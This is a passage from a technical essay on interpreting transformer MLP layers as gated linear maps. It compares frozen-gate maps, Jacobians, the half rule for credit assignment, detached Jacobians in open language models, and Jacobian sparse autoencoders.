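The linear map for each input is the sum of ½W₂W₁, which is the same for every input, and a correction that depends on the input's gates. The two terms have the same average size, but the corrections for perpendicular inputs are uncorrelated. This suggests that a substitute built from gated linear maps should include one map that is always on, and some trained mixtures do develop a shared expert of this kind.

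The shared part also explains why one affine map can sometimes approximate an entire layer. For random inputs of equal length, the best single affine map would explain about 73 percent of the variance in this idealized layer's output. (In units of the pre-activation's variance, a neuron's output has variance ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34, of which the linear half contributes 0.25.) In the trained GPT-2, Whipp's single map did far better than this on the third layer and far worse on the ninth. The comparison is loose because real inputs are not random and GPT-2 has smooth gates.

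How often neurons are on probably explains some of the difference. If each neuron were on for a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, the cosine between the maps at unrelated inputs would be p rather than 0.5. In a layer where each neuron is on for 5 percent of tokens, the cosine would be 0.05, so the maps at unrelated tokens would have very little in common.

### What researchers have measured in language models

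The number of boundaries near real data is more informative than the total number of regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines local complexity as the average density of boundaries over a dataset, and proves a bound linking this density to how much the network's output varies across the input space. Such theory covers ReLU networks, but for current language models, researchers have mostly recorded which gates are on and how the output responds.

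In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". They took the last token's vector after the first layer and moved in 50 steps along the straight line from one prompt's vector to the other's. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its output had moved. The output changed at a steady rate between similar prompts, but between dissimilar prompts it barely changed near either end and jumped in the middle.

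In the smallest model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had different signs at the two ends of the line, while the output jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the "stable regions" between such jumps are much larger than linear regions. This evidence is indirect because they compared gates only at the two ends, so the sign changes may have clustered at the jump instead of being spread along the line.

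Unlike the number of regions, the jumps depend on training. In randomly initialized models, the output changed almost steadily along the line, much as the idealized calculation suggests. The jumps appeared during training and were sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Their measurements cover nearly the whole model, including attention, so they can't show how much of a jump comes from any one MLP layer.

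*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* recorded which neurons were on in individual layers of GPT-2 small across 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, counting a neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.1. In the last layer, neuron 2 was on for 78.3 percent of tokens and neuron 2123 for 11.3 percent. Both were on for 18,259 tokens, compared with about 44,200 expected if they were independent.

Neuron 2 belongs to a group of seven neurons that are on for most tokens. Neuron 2123 was on for 0.5 percent of tokens when all seven were on, compared with 94.7 percent when none were. The layer's output was also 2.8 times longer when none were on. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such relation. Among 1,000 random choices of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, none showed as large a difference, although 220 overlapped as rarely as the chosen ones did.

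So the gates in this layer are far from independent, and some combinations occur in text much more often than others. This makes it more plausible that a limited set of maps could describe the layer. But the paper selected these eight neurons because their behavior differed most between two kinds of tokens, and it found no comparable arrangement in the middle layers.

### The polytope lens and its three predictions

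Black and colleagues call their proposal the polytope lens because a region with flat sides is a polytope. There are far too many regions to interpret one by one, so they group regions with similar spline codes, which can span several layers. They suggest that a group of nearby regions could be the basic unit of meaning in a network.

The grouping is based on the idea that regions with similar codes have similar affine maps. Black and colleagues argue that this should hold in expectation if no neuron has unusually large weights. In the idealized layer above, if a fraction h of the gates differ, the average cosine between the maps is exactly 1 − h. Black and colleagues derived three predictions from the proposal and tested them on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and in part on GPT-2 small.

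**Directions with several meanings cross several regions, each with one meaning.** A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If the prediction is right, the noses and the poles should fall in separate groups of regions. Black and colleagues clustered hidden activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and found that most clusters had a single recognizable meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2. They also found recognizable clusters of spline codes, including one that grouped "http" with "https".

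This supports the second half of the prediction more than the first. They clustered the full activation vectors, so the result shows that inputs with similar meanings lie close together, not that a particular direction with several meanings breaks up into clean pieces. They also ran a test that could have favored regions over directions. They used a standard method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 small and compared them with the clusters of codes. The directions were largely consistent in meaning across regions. This suggests that ordinary directions capture a good part of what the layer represents.

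**Boundaries are denser where meanings change.** The small gap in boundary density described earlier, which appeared only in the trained image classifier, supports this prediction. Black and colleagues also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's and estimated the density of boundaries along the way. The density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they describe this trend as relatively weak. They measured only images, so the prediction remains open for text.

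**Boundaries between linear regions limit how far a direction keeps its meaning.** Scaling up a hidden vector would not change the top class in a purely linear network, but it can in InceptionV1. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. They predicted that such changes would happen where the vector crosses many boundaries.

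The results only partly agreed, because dense boundaries marked the inner limit of a direction's meaning but not the outer one. As a vector shrank toward zero, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to the origin. This shell appeared even for random vectors, but not in an untrained network. As the vector grew longer, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class often changed. One reason could be that lengthening a vector moves the output a long way even if the affine map stays the same, so the class can change without many gates flipping.

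This test would probably be less informative in a transformer, because a normalization step rescales each token's vector before the MLP layer. In a single layer without biases, scaling the input never flips a gate, because every boundary passes through the origin.

### Whether groups of regions can be combined

Suppose we want to identify what photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. If "sunny" is a direction, we can try adding it to the duck's activation vector, but a cluster of regions gives us nothing obvious to add. Clustering also puts each input in exactly one group, so sunny ducks need their own cluster, separate from ducks and sunny days. With many features, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

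Black and colleagues accept this objection. They note that clustering amounts to allowing only one feature to be active at a time, and they call this clearly not optimal for breaking a network into parts. Later work that groups inputs by region has addressed the problem in different ways.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that counting regions doesn't by itself make a model interpretable. They label a hidden vector's region with the token the model would predict if that vector went through the remaining layers with no further information from other tokens. For models with smooth activation functions, they first assume a piecewise-linear approximation. Grouping regions by label reduces their enormous number to at most one group per token in the model's vocabulary. But the label only identifies the predicted token, not the computation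 that produces it. It can also change within a single linear region, because different affine outputs can be largest at different points in the region.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) model the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as up to 32,000 overlapping clouds of points, each with its own center and ten directions of variation. A cloud might cover films in general, with directions that separate the genres. Moving activations toward a cloud's center steered the models' text better than SAE features did in most settings. However, the clouds follow where the data are dense, not where gates switch, so the steering result is not evidence that activation patterns are the right units.

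Lee Sharkey, a co-lead author on the polytope paper, answered the objection by proposing to look for directions rather than clusters in the space of codes. Such a direction would be a set of gates that tend to switch together, and several directions could be active at once. If the directions didn't interact, one could understand the network's function by adding them up. But Sharkey strongly expected them to interact, and had no solution for the cases where addition fails.

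Within one ReLU layer, the linear maps contributed by different sets of neurons add if the sets don't overlap, because each active neuron contributes the same rank-1 part regardless of which other gates are open. A set that switches on together adds a linear map whose rank is at most the number of neurons in the set. Addition fails if two sets share a neuron, because that neuron's part counts only once. It also fails if the code covers several layers, because the matrices of successive layers multiply.

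## What smooth and multiplicative gates change

Few current language models use ReLU, so the exact account in terms of linear regions does not apply to their MLP layers. Part of it survives. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) and Swish(z) = z·σ(z) are still a gate times the linear term z, and these graded gates can go on the diagonal of D(x) just as the zeros and ones of a ReLU layer do. The formula

f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

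then holds at every input. Holding D(x) fixed at its value for one input gives the frozen-gate map, whose matrix is W₂D(x)W₁.

But D(x) now changes with almost every change in the input. In a ReLU layer, only one affine map matches the layer's output throughout a region, and this determines which A(x) to use. A smooth layer has no such regions, so A(x) can't be chosen this way. The frozen-gate map still gives the right output at x, but no longer gives the right response to small changes in the input.

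### Choosing a region by probability

A ReLU neuron picks the larger of two affine pieces, 0 and z. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk replace this choice with an average, weighted by how probable each piece is. They suppose that the neuron's input came from one of two clusters of points with the same Gaussian noise. The "off" cluster is centered at the origin and the "on" cluster at the neuron's weight vector. Given an input, the probability of the "on" cluster is

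eᶻ / (e⁰ + eᶻ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) = σ(z)

The weighted average of the two pieces is (1 − σ(z))·0 + σ(z)·z = z·σ(z), which is Swish.

A ReLU neuron matches k-means only at one particular value of the bias, but these clusters allow any value because the bias also sets each cluster's prior probability. For neuron 3 in the earlier example, whose bias is 1 below the k-means value, the "on" cluster has prior odds of e⁻¹, or a probability of 0.27.

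Balestriero and Baraniuk then add a parameter β between 0 and 1. They choose the weights on the two pieces to maximize β times the weighted average plus (1 − β) times the entropy of the weights. The entropy is largest when the weights are equal. The solution is the gate σ(ηz) with η = β/(1 − β), so 1/η acts as a temperature. At β = ½ the neuron is ordinary Swish. As β approaches 1, the temperature falls to zero and the gate approaches ReLU's step function. As β approaches 0, the gate approaches ½ for every input, and the neuron becomes the linear function z/2. For z = 1, the gate is 0.53 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.9999 at β = 0.9. Setting η = 1.7 closely approximates GELU.

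Rescaling a network's weights can also change the gate's effective temperature. Doubling a Swish neuron's input weights and bias doubles z, which sharpens the gate exactly as doubling η would, and halving the output weights restores the output's scale. How closely a Swish layer resembles a ReLU layer therefore depends on the size of its pre-activations, which training determines.

A smooth gate's value carries some information about how far the input is from the boundary, which a hard gate discards. Reading that value as a probability is harder to justify for a whole layer, because the derivation gives each neuron its own model of the input. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that one shared model would give the same independent gates if the neurons' weight vectors were all perpendicular, but 3,072 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

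### The slope is the gate plus a correction

Write γ(z) for the gate, so that a neuron computes γ(z)·z. By the product rule, its slope is γ(z) + z·γ′(z). The Jacobian of the whole layer is therefore

J(x) = W₂ diag(γ(zᵢ)) W₁ + W₂ diag(zᵢγ′(zᵢ)) W₁

The first term is the frozen-gate map, and the second comes from the change in the gates themselves. In a ReLU layer the second term is zero inside every region. For Swish, γ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which gives these values:

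| z | Gate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

The gate and the slope agree exactly at z = 0 and nearly agree when z is far from zero. They differ most at z = ±1.54, by 0.22. For a positive z of moderate size, the frozen gate understates the response by up to about a fifth. The absolute error is the same at the corresponding negative z, but the response there is much smaller. At z = −1 the gate is almost four times the slope, and below z = −1.28 it has the wrong sign, because Swish rises slightly as z becomes more negative. A sharper gate σ(ηz) has the same largest error, but at z = ±1.54/η, so the error affects a narrower range of inputs.

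These errors partly cancel in the layer as a whole. In the idealized layer with independent random weights and standard normal pre-activations, the cosine between the frozen-gate matrix and the Jacobian is about 0.97 for both GELU and Swish. That still means an error of about 25 percent in the predicted response to a small random change. The match could be better or worse in a trained layer, depending on how many of its pre-activations lie between about 1 and 3 in absolute value.

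A neuron's output is γ(z)·z at pre-activation z and zero at 0, so the gate γ(z) is the average slope of the activation function between 0 and z. For Swish, the slope rises from 0.5 at 0 to 1.09 at 2, and it averages 0.88 over that range. The frozen gate therefore correctly predicts how the output changes if the pre-activation drops to zero, while the slope at z predicts how it changes if the pre-activation shifts slightly.

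Whether to use the frozen-gate map or the tangent line depends on the purpose. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output. Multiplying each input by its slope doesn't achieve this. At z = 2 the product is 2.18 but the output is 1.76, a surplus of z²σ′(z) = 0.42. *MambaLRP* removes the surplus by freezing the gate. To predict a response, one would instead keep the slope and subtract the surplus as a constant, which gives the tangent line 1.09z − 0.42. The choice doesn't arise for a ReLU neuron, because its tangent line and frozen-gate map are the same.

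### SwiGLU squares its input

The errors so far are modest because a Swish gate stays between 0 and 1. SwiGLU's gate has no upper limit. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use a close relative with GELU in the gate. For one neuron, let p = gᵢ·x and q = uᵢ·x, where gᵢ and uᵢ are its rows of G and U (many papers call these matrices W_gate and W_up). The neuron's value before the output weights is

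a = Swish(p)·q = σ(p)·p·q

This is the product of two linear functions, p and q, and a graded switch, σ(p), that lies between 0 and 1. When p is large, σ(p) is close to 1, so a is close to pq. With p = 4 and q = 3, a is 11.8. Doubling the input doubles both p and q, and a rises to 48.0, about four times as much. With the gate Swish(p) frozen at its first value, a would rise only to 23.6.

The same problem appears for small changes. If the input grows by 1 percent, a grows by 1 percent under the frozen-gate map. The true growth is 2 + p(1 − σ(p)) percent, which is between 2 and 2.28 percent when p is positive. For these neurons, the frozen-gate map gives between 44 and 50 percent of the true response to scaling.

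Near zero the neuron is quadratic too, since σ(p) is close to ½ and a is therefore close to ½pq. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives the same square and factor of one half for a SwiGLU block whose weights shrink toward zero. It also notes that the squaring compounds across blocks, so two in a row give a fourth power.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the Jacobian of a SwiGLU layer as a gating term and a "gating-sensitivity" term. In the notation used here, that is

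J(x) = W₂ [diag(Swish(Gx)) U + diag((Ux) ⊙ Swish′(Gx)) G]

The first term is again the frozen-gate map. In a plain Swish layer, both terms contain the same rows of W₁, so freezing the gates gets the size of each neuron's contribution wrong but not its direction. Here the second term contains the rows of G, which the frozen-gate map leaves out. If a change in the input changes p but not q, the output changes, but the frozen-gate map predicts no change.

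For the neuron with p = 4 and q = 3, the true gradient is 3.16gᵢ + 3.93uᵢ, and the frozen-gate map keeps only 3.93uᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that gᵢ and uᵢ are roughly perpendicular in the models they surveyed. If they also have equal length, the missing term, 3.16gᵢ, is 63 percent as long as the true gradient.

### Normalization removes only part of the problem

The normalization step before the MLP layer keeps the layer's input almost unchanged when the residual stream vector doubles, so the layer's output does not quadruple. The squaring might therefore seem harmless in practice.

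But normalization fixes only the vector's length, and its direction can still change. Suppose the vector's component along some direction s is 0.3 of its length in one context and 0.6 in another. If a neuron's p and q are both proportional to s·x, its output is four times as large in the second context, although the two vectors are equally long.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces unusually large hidden values in Llama 2 7B, which appear in a few channels and only for a few tokens, to this kind of squaring. The paper approximates each output coordinate of the responsible MLP layers as a quadratic function of the normalized input. For a few coordinates, one direction s dominates and the output is approximately λ(s·x)² with a very large λ, so tokens whose vectors line up with s get the extreme values. The paper calls such a layer a "directional quadratic amplifier". Freezing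 the gates at such a token would give a map that predicts only about half of the change in output as the token's vector turns toward or away from s.

### Either factor can be the gate

The Swish side of SwiGLU is called the "gate" for historical reasons. When σ(p) is close to 1, the neuron's output is approximately pq, and p and q play the same role. The neuron can then be treated as linear in either one with the other held fixed.

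Take gᵢ = (1, 0), uᵢ = (0, 1) and x = (4, 3), and set σ(p) to 1 to keep the numbers simple. The neuron then computes x₁x₂ = 12. The table compares several linear maps at this point, where each map is a row of weights to multiply by x:

| Choice | Map | Map times x | Predicted change if x₁ rises by 0.1 | Predicted change if x₂ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze p | (0, 4) | 12 | 0 | 0.4 |
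| Freeze q | (3, 0) | 12 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average of the two | (1.5, 2) | 12 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Freeze nothing (gradient) | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first three maps reproduce the output, as would any other weighted average of the first two. Only the gradient predicts both changes correctly, but it gives twice the output and needs a constant of −12 to correct this. The bare equation f(x) = A(x)x + b(x) was uninformative because A(x) and b(x) could be chosen freely, and some of that freedom has returned here. Two people could freeze "the gate" of this neuron in different ways and disagree completely about which input the neuron depends on.

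### Splitting the credit in half

Researchers who trace a model's output back to its parts have to settle this somehow. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for doing so, passes the output's value backward as credit and requires each layer to hand on exactly as much as it receives. Multiplying the gradient by the input would break this rule at every product, as the 24 in the table shows. The usual remedy is the half rule, which treats half of the product as a constant:

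y = ½·pq + ½·[pq]frozen

The output is unchanged, but its gradient is now half the true one (the average in the table's third row), so each factor receives half of the credit.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combine this rule with frozen Swish and GELU gates to estimate which parts of a model matter for its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the rule conserves credit. They freeze only σ(p), so doubling the input to a layer without biases quadruples its output. The gradient times the input is then exactly twice the output, by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Without the halving, credit would double at each gated MLP layer on a path, so a path through five such layers would receive 32 times its proper share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same half rule to gated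 layers.

The half rule gives the average response along the straight line from zero to x, just as the frozen gate did for a Swish neuron. The gradient of pq grows in proportion to the distance traveled along that line, so its average is half the response at x.

Experiments also provide some evidence for the half rule. In the MambaLRP work, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with freezing one factor at the products in Mamba models. They scored each method's attributions by masking inputs step by step and tracking the effect on the output. Higher scores are better, and the half rule scored 1.98 against 1.58 on film reviews and 4.72 against 3.59 on photographs. They attribute the difference to the half rule keeping the direction of the gradient. They did not test freezing the other factor, because in Mamba that factor carries the information from earlier in the text. The products in Mamba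 also multiply different things from those in a SwiGLU layer, so the result is only indirect evidence for using the half rule in MLP layers.

*GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023), which explains a network that analyzes brain scans, uses another way to split the credit: in proportion to the size of each factor. The paper contrasts this with an earlier rule, designed for another type of network, that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. If the factors are 4 and 3, an equal split gives the first factor 50 percent of the credit, and the proportional rule gives it 57 percent. The earlier rule gives it everything if it counts as the signal and nothing if it counts as the gate. The choice of rule is a convention, and we can't tell from the output alone which one is right.

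### A sum of rank-1 maps, each with its own gate

If one accepts the usual choice of gate, the whole SwiGLU layer has a simple form:

f(x) = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ·x) vᵢuᵢᵀx

Here vᵢ is column i of W₂. Each neuron contributes the rank-1 matrix vᵢuᵢᵀ, multiplied by a gate that the neuron computes from its own weights gᵢ. The equation is exact for every input. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) derive this form for the part of the layer before W₂ in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, and describe it as a mixture of linear experts of rank at most 1, one per neuron.

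The SwiGLU formula resembles the one for a ReLU layer, where the rank-1 parts were vᵢwᵢᵀ. But a ReLU gate uses the same weights as the part it controls, so the part contributes nothing when the gate opens. A SwiGLU gate uses different weights from its part and is slightly negative when p is below zero. Oldfield and colleagues point out that these gates are not sparse and can be negative, so nothing pushes the experts to specialize.

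The form does well on two of the four conditions, since it has a few thousand parts and each gate depends on a single weighted sum. It fails on right response because the parts don't capture how the output changes as x moves along gᵢ. Either factor can be treated as the gate, so the same layer is also a sum of the matrices vᵢgᵢᵀ with gates σ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x). These matrices project the input onto the directions gᵢ instead of uᵢ.

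### Two directions for each neuron

A strongly active neuron does have a preferred direction, which depends on both sets of weights. The product of two numbers is a difference of two squares:

pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)²

Since p + q = (uᵢ + gᵢ)·x and p − q = −(uᵢ − gᵢ)·x, the neuron compares how strongly the input lies along two directions, uᵢ + gᵢ and uᵢ − gᵢ. In many papers' matrix notation, these are rows of W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate. If uᵢ and gᵢ are equally long, the two directions are perpendicular, and among inputs of a given length, pq is largest along uᵢ + gᵢ and most negative along uᵢ − gᵢ. If their lengths differ, the same holds after dividing each by its length.

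The gradient gives the same directions. For large p, it is approximately q·gᵢ + p·uᵢ. When p and q are about equal, it points along uᵢ + gᵢ, and when q is close to −p, it points along uᵢ − gᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the directions this way and call them the neuron's effective encoders. They found that when activations in Gemma 3 4B are large, p is mostly positive and q is positive about as often as negative. When they averaged the gradients over the strong activations of 300 neurons from three layers, the results roughly matched the two predicted directions. They therefore count each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation, when they compare neurons with transcoders.

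The match weakens when the two factors are far apart. With p = 10 and q = 1, the gradient points almost along uᵢ, and its cosine with uᵢ + gᵢ is only 0.77 if the two rows are perpendicular and equally long. At weak activations, σ(p) is no longer close to 1, so the derivation doesn't apply.

The neuron is also nonlinear along a known direction. When p = q, it computes ¼v², where v = (uᵢ + gᵢ)·x, so freezing the gate again gives half the true slope.

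### A quadratic description instead

If strongly active neurons are quadratic, one could describe them that way from the start. Lee Sharkey made this suggestion in 2023, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), for layers that leave out the Swish and compute W₂[(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)]. Such bilinear layers need no gates that depend on the input. For any direction r in the output, the layer computes xᵀBx, where the symmetric matrix B depends only on the weights and on r. Splitting B into its eigenvectors eⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ gives

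r·f(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ(eⱼ·x)²

This formula holds for every input without changing the numbers λⱼ, and its derivatives are correct everywhere. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found interpretable eigenvectors in networks they had trained with such layers.

For existing SwiGLU layers, a quadratic formula is only an approximation. For a rough estimate of how good it could be, suppose p and q are independent standard normal variables. The best linear function of the input then explains only 12 percent of the variance in Swish(p)·q, while the best quadratic function explains 82 percent. (For the idealized ReLU layer, the best affine map explained about 73 percent.) The remaining 18 percent comes from the switch σ(p), which mostly shuts the neuron off when p is negative. A single quadratic can't match both pq when p is positive and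 almost nothing when p is negative.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best linear and quadratic approximations of ordinary and gated layers with Gaussian inputs. In simple image classifiers with ReLU, the approximations explained most of the variance. The paper also used features from the approximations to construct small image changes that fooled the original network, which suggests that they captured some of how the network responds to changes in its input, as well as its outputs. It suggests applying the method to transformers in future work but does not test this. It acknowledges a serious limit: little can be done if the best quadratic is poor, because higher-degree polynomials quickly become too large to write down.

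Even the quadratic description can be hard to read. A SwiGLU layer with GPT-2's 768 inputs and outputs has 768 eigenvectors for each output coordinate, or about 590,000, compared with 2,048 neurons. The quadratic description's advantage over the gated-linear one depends on a few eigenvectors accounting for most of the output, as they seem to in Llama 2 7B's extreme activations.

One compromise is to freeze only the switch σ(p) and let the product pq vary, as Arora and colleagues do before they apply the half rule. The resulting map is quadratic, with a gate between 0 and 1. For the neuron with p = 4 and q = 3, its gradient is off by about 4 percent, compared with 63 percent for the frozen-gate map. This suggests that "input-gated quadratic map" better describes a strongly active SwiGLU neuron. But a quadratic map lacks the main attraction of linear maps, because the effects of separate changes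 no longer add. Starting from a product of 4 and 3, raising the first factor by 1 adds 3 and raising the second by 1 adds 4, but raising both adds 8 rather than 7.

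## What a linear explanation at one input shows and leaves out

Freezing an MLP layer's gates at one input turns the layer into a linear map that gives the same output for that input. Also freezing parts of attention and normalization extends the method to a whole language model. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other open models. For each prompt, this produces one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

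### What Golden freezes

The normalization step divides a token's vector by the typical size of its entries, and Golden treats this divisor as a constant. Golden also fixes the gate in the activation function, which for Llama 3's SwiGLU layers means fixing Swish(Gx) and letting Ux vary. An attention layer gives each token a weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens' vectors, and Golden fixes the weights. Each step then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The method relies on linear layers without biases, which many open models have, so no constant term is left over at the end.

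Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian, after the command that makes the software treat a value as constant when computing derivatives. In the first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the reconstructed output had a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The October 2025 journal version uses 64-bit arithmetic and reports an error below 10⁻¹³. These errors shrink with the rounding error of the number format. If the reconstruction were only approximate, its error would stop shrinking at some point, however many digits the computer kept.

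### Why the reconstruction is exact

At the chosen input, each frozen operation returns the same value as the original, so the next operation receives the same input as before, and the final outputs match. This holds for any weights, as does the exact description of a ReLU layer, so the tiny error isn't evidence about what the model has learned.

The linear explanation also isn't exact at nearby inputs, and normalization is the clearest example. The root mean square of the entries of the vector (3, 4) is 3.54, so normalization returns (0.85, 1.13). If the input doubles to (6, 8), the divisor doubles too and the output stays the same. With the divisor frozen at 3.54, the output would double to (1.70, 2.26). Freezing the divisor therefore overestimates the response to scaling, whereas freezing the gate in a SwiGLU neuron underestimates it.

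The ordinary Jacobian, which also counts the changes in gates and divisors, correctly predicts that scaling (3, 4) slightly has no effect on the normalized vector. For the same reason, multiplying this Jacobian by (3, 4) gives zero instead of the output. Golden found that for whole models, too, the ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the output.

Both versions of the paper say that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and is "extremely different" a short distance away. The first version nevertheless calls the models "locally linear", which suggests that the same map works for nearby inputs, as it does within a linear region of a ReLU layer. The journal version calls them "pointwise" linear instead. It also limits its main claim to models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas the first version's claim extended to a compressed Llama 3.3 with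 70 billion.

Golden suggests that accuracy nearby matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between. That is true in ordinary use, but people who want to explain a prediction often ask how it would change if one word were different, and the frozen map can't be used to predict that either. Each token's matrix depends on the whole prompt, so replacing one word also changes the matrices of other tokens.

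### What the matrices contain

In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so explaining one prediction from an eight-token prompt takes about 75 million numbers. To make them readable, Golden uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Term k multiplies the input's component along the direction vₖ by σₖ and outputs the result along uₖ. Golden then looks up which tokens these directions correspond to. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decode to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". The input directions decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to the prompt.

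The first term also dominates. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It equals 1 for a matrix of rank 1. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

We could see much of this pattern without learning anything about the model. The matrix f(x)xᵀ/|x|², which satisfies the bare equation for any function, has rank 1. Its output direction is the model's output, which decodes to the predicted token, and its input direction is the input, which decodes to a word in the prompt. The detached Jacobian is built from the model's weights, but we would need to compare it with this rank-1 matrix to know how much the Jacobian's leading term adds.

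The weaker terms are more informative, because the rank-1 matrix has none. For the phrase "The broken", Qwen 3's second output direction decodes to the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. Golden counted this kind of link across languages in 38 of the 100 phrases. In 33, Qwen 3's weaker directions contained what looked like word fragments.

Golden also computed these matrices layer by layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the bridge prompt gave unintelligible tokens in the early layers, while words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" were clear by layer 25, and the predicted word "only" became prominent later. Some of the interpretations are generous. Golden describes one group of tokens in the final layer as locations with notable bridges, but the group includes "Kuwait", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa".

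A steering experiment comes closer to testing the maps on new inputs. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B produced text about a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes such results as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content.

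However, a matrix close to rank 1 gives outputs in nearly the same direction for any input, so using it is much like adding a fixed "Bridge" vector, a standard way to steer a model. The three published examples suggest that the output direction is meaningful, but they don't show that the map describes how the model processes the new prompt.

### Jacobian SAEs: a simpler map between features

Golden's matrices reproduce the output exactly at a given input, but they don't reliably predict how the output changes when the input changes. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the ordinary Jacobian of a single MLP layer and tests how well it predicts the effects of larger changes.

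Two SAEs, trained together, encode the vectors entering the layer and the vectors leaving it. Each SAE keeps only the 32 most active features on a token. A combined function rebuilds the layer's input from the active input features, runs the layer, and encodes the result as output features. Its Jacobian holds the slope of each output feature with respect to each input feature. Although each SAE has tens of thousands of features, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes per token can be nonzero.

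The training objective adds a penalty on those slopes to the usual reconstruction errors:

|x − x̂|² + |y − ŷ|² + (λ/32²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The penalty pushes most slopes toward zero, so each output feature depends on only a few input features. Farnik and colleagues compare this to computer code, where a function with 5 arguments is much easier to understand than one with 32,000. Training a pair of SAEs this way takes about twice as long as training one standard SAE.

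On Pythia-410m, a small open model with GELU layers, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the features were about as interpretable as those of standard SAEs. Farnik and colleagues found that the slopes shrank a little overall, but that most of the effect came from their becoming more concentrated in a few large slopes. They checked this because a penalty of this kind could shrink all the slopes by the same factor, which would make nothing simpler.

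They also repeated the training on a copy of the model with random weights. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty had a larger effect there. This control is useful because earlier work had found that standard SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. The sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the layer learned.

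### How much the 97.7 percent figure shows

A slope describes only very small changes, so a zero slope doesn't guarantee that a feature is irrelevant. To test larger changes, Farnik and colleagues lowered one input feature by 1, a substantial amount given that the median active value was 2.5. They held the other input features fixed and recorded how much each output feature changed. If the relationship is a straight line, the change should equal the slope in size. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, it nearly did for 97.7 percent of 10 million feature pairs.

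Yet in many of these matches, both numbers are probably close to zero. For a typical pair of features in this layer, the slope is only about 0.0007 in absolute value (the mean over pairs is 0.0019), so lowering the input feature by 1 should change the output feature by about 0.0007. The largest slopes are hundreds of times greater. For example, the slope is 0.40 for one pair whose input and output features both activate on words like "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t".

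The paper's Appendix B examines the failures but doesn't separate the successes by the size of the effect. A rule that always predicted no change might also score well, especially since the training penalty pushes slopes toward zero.

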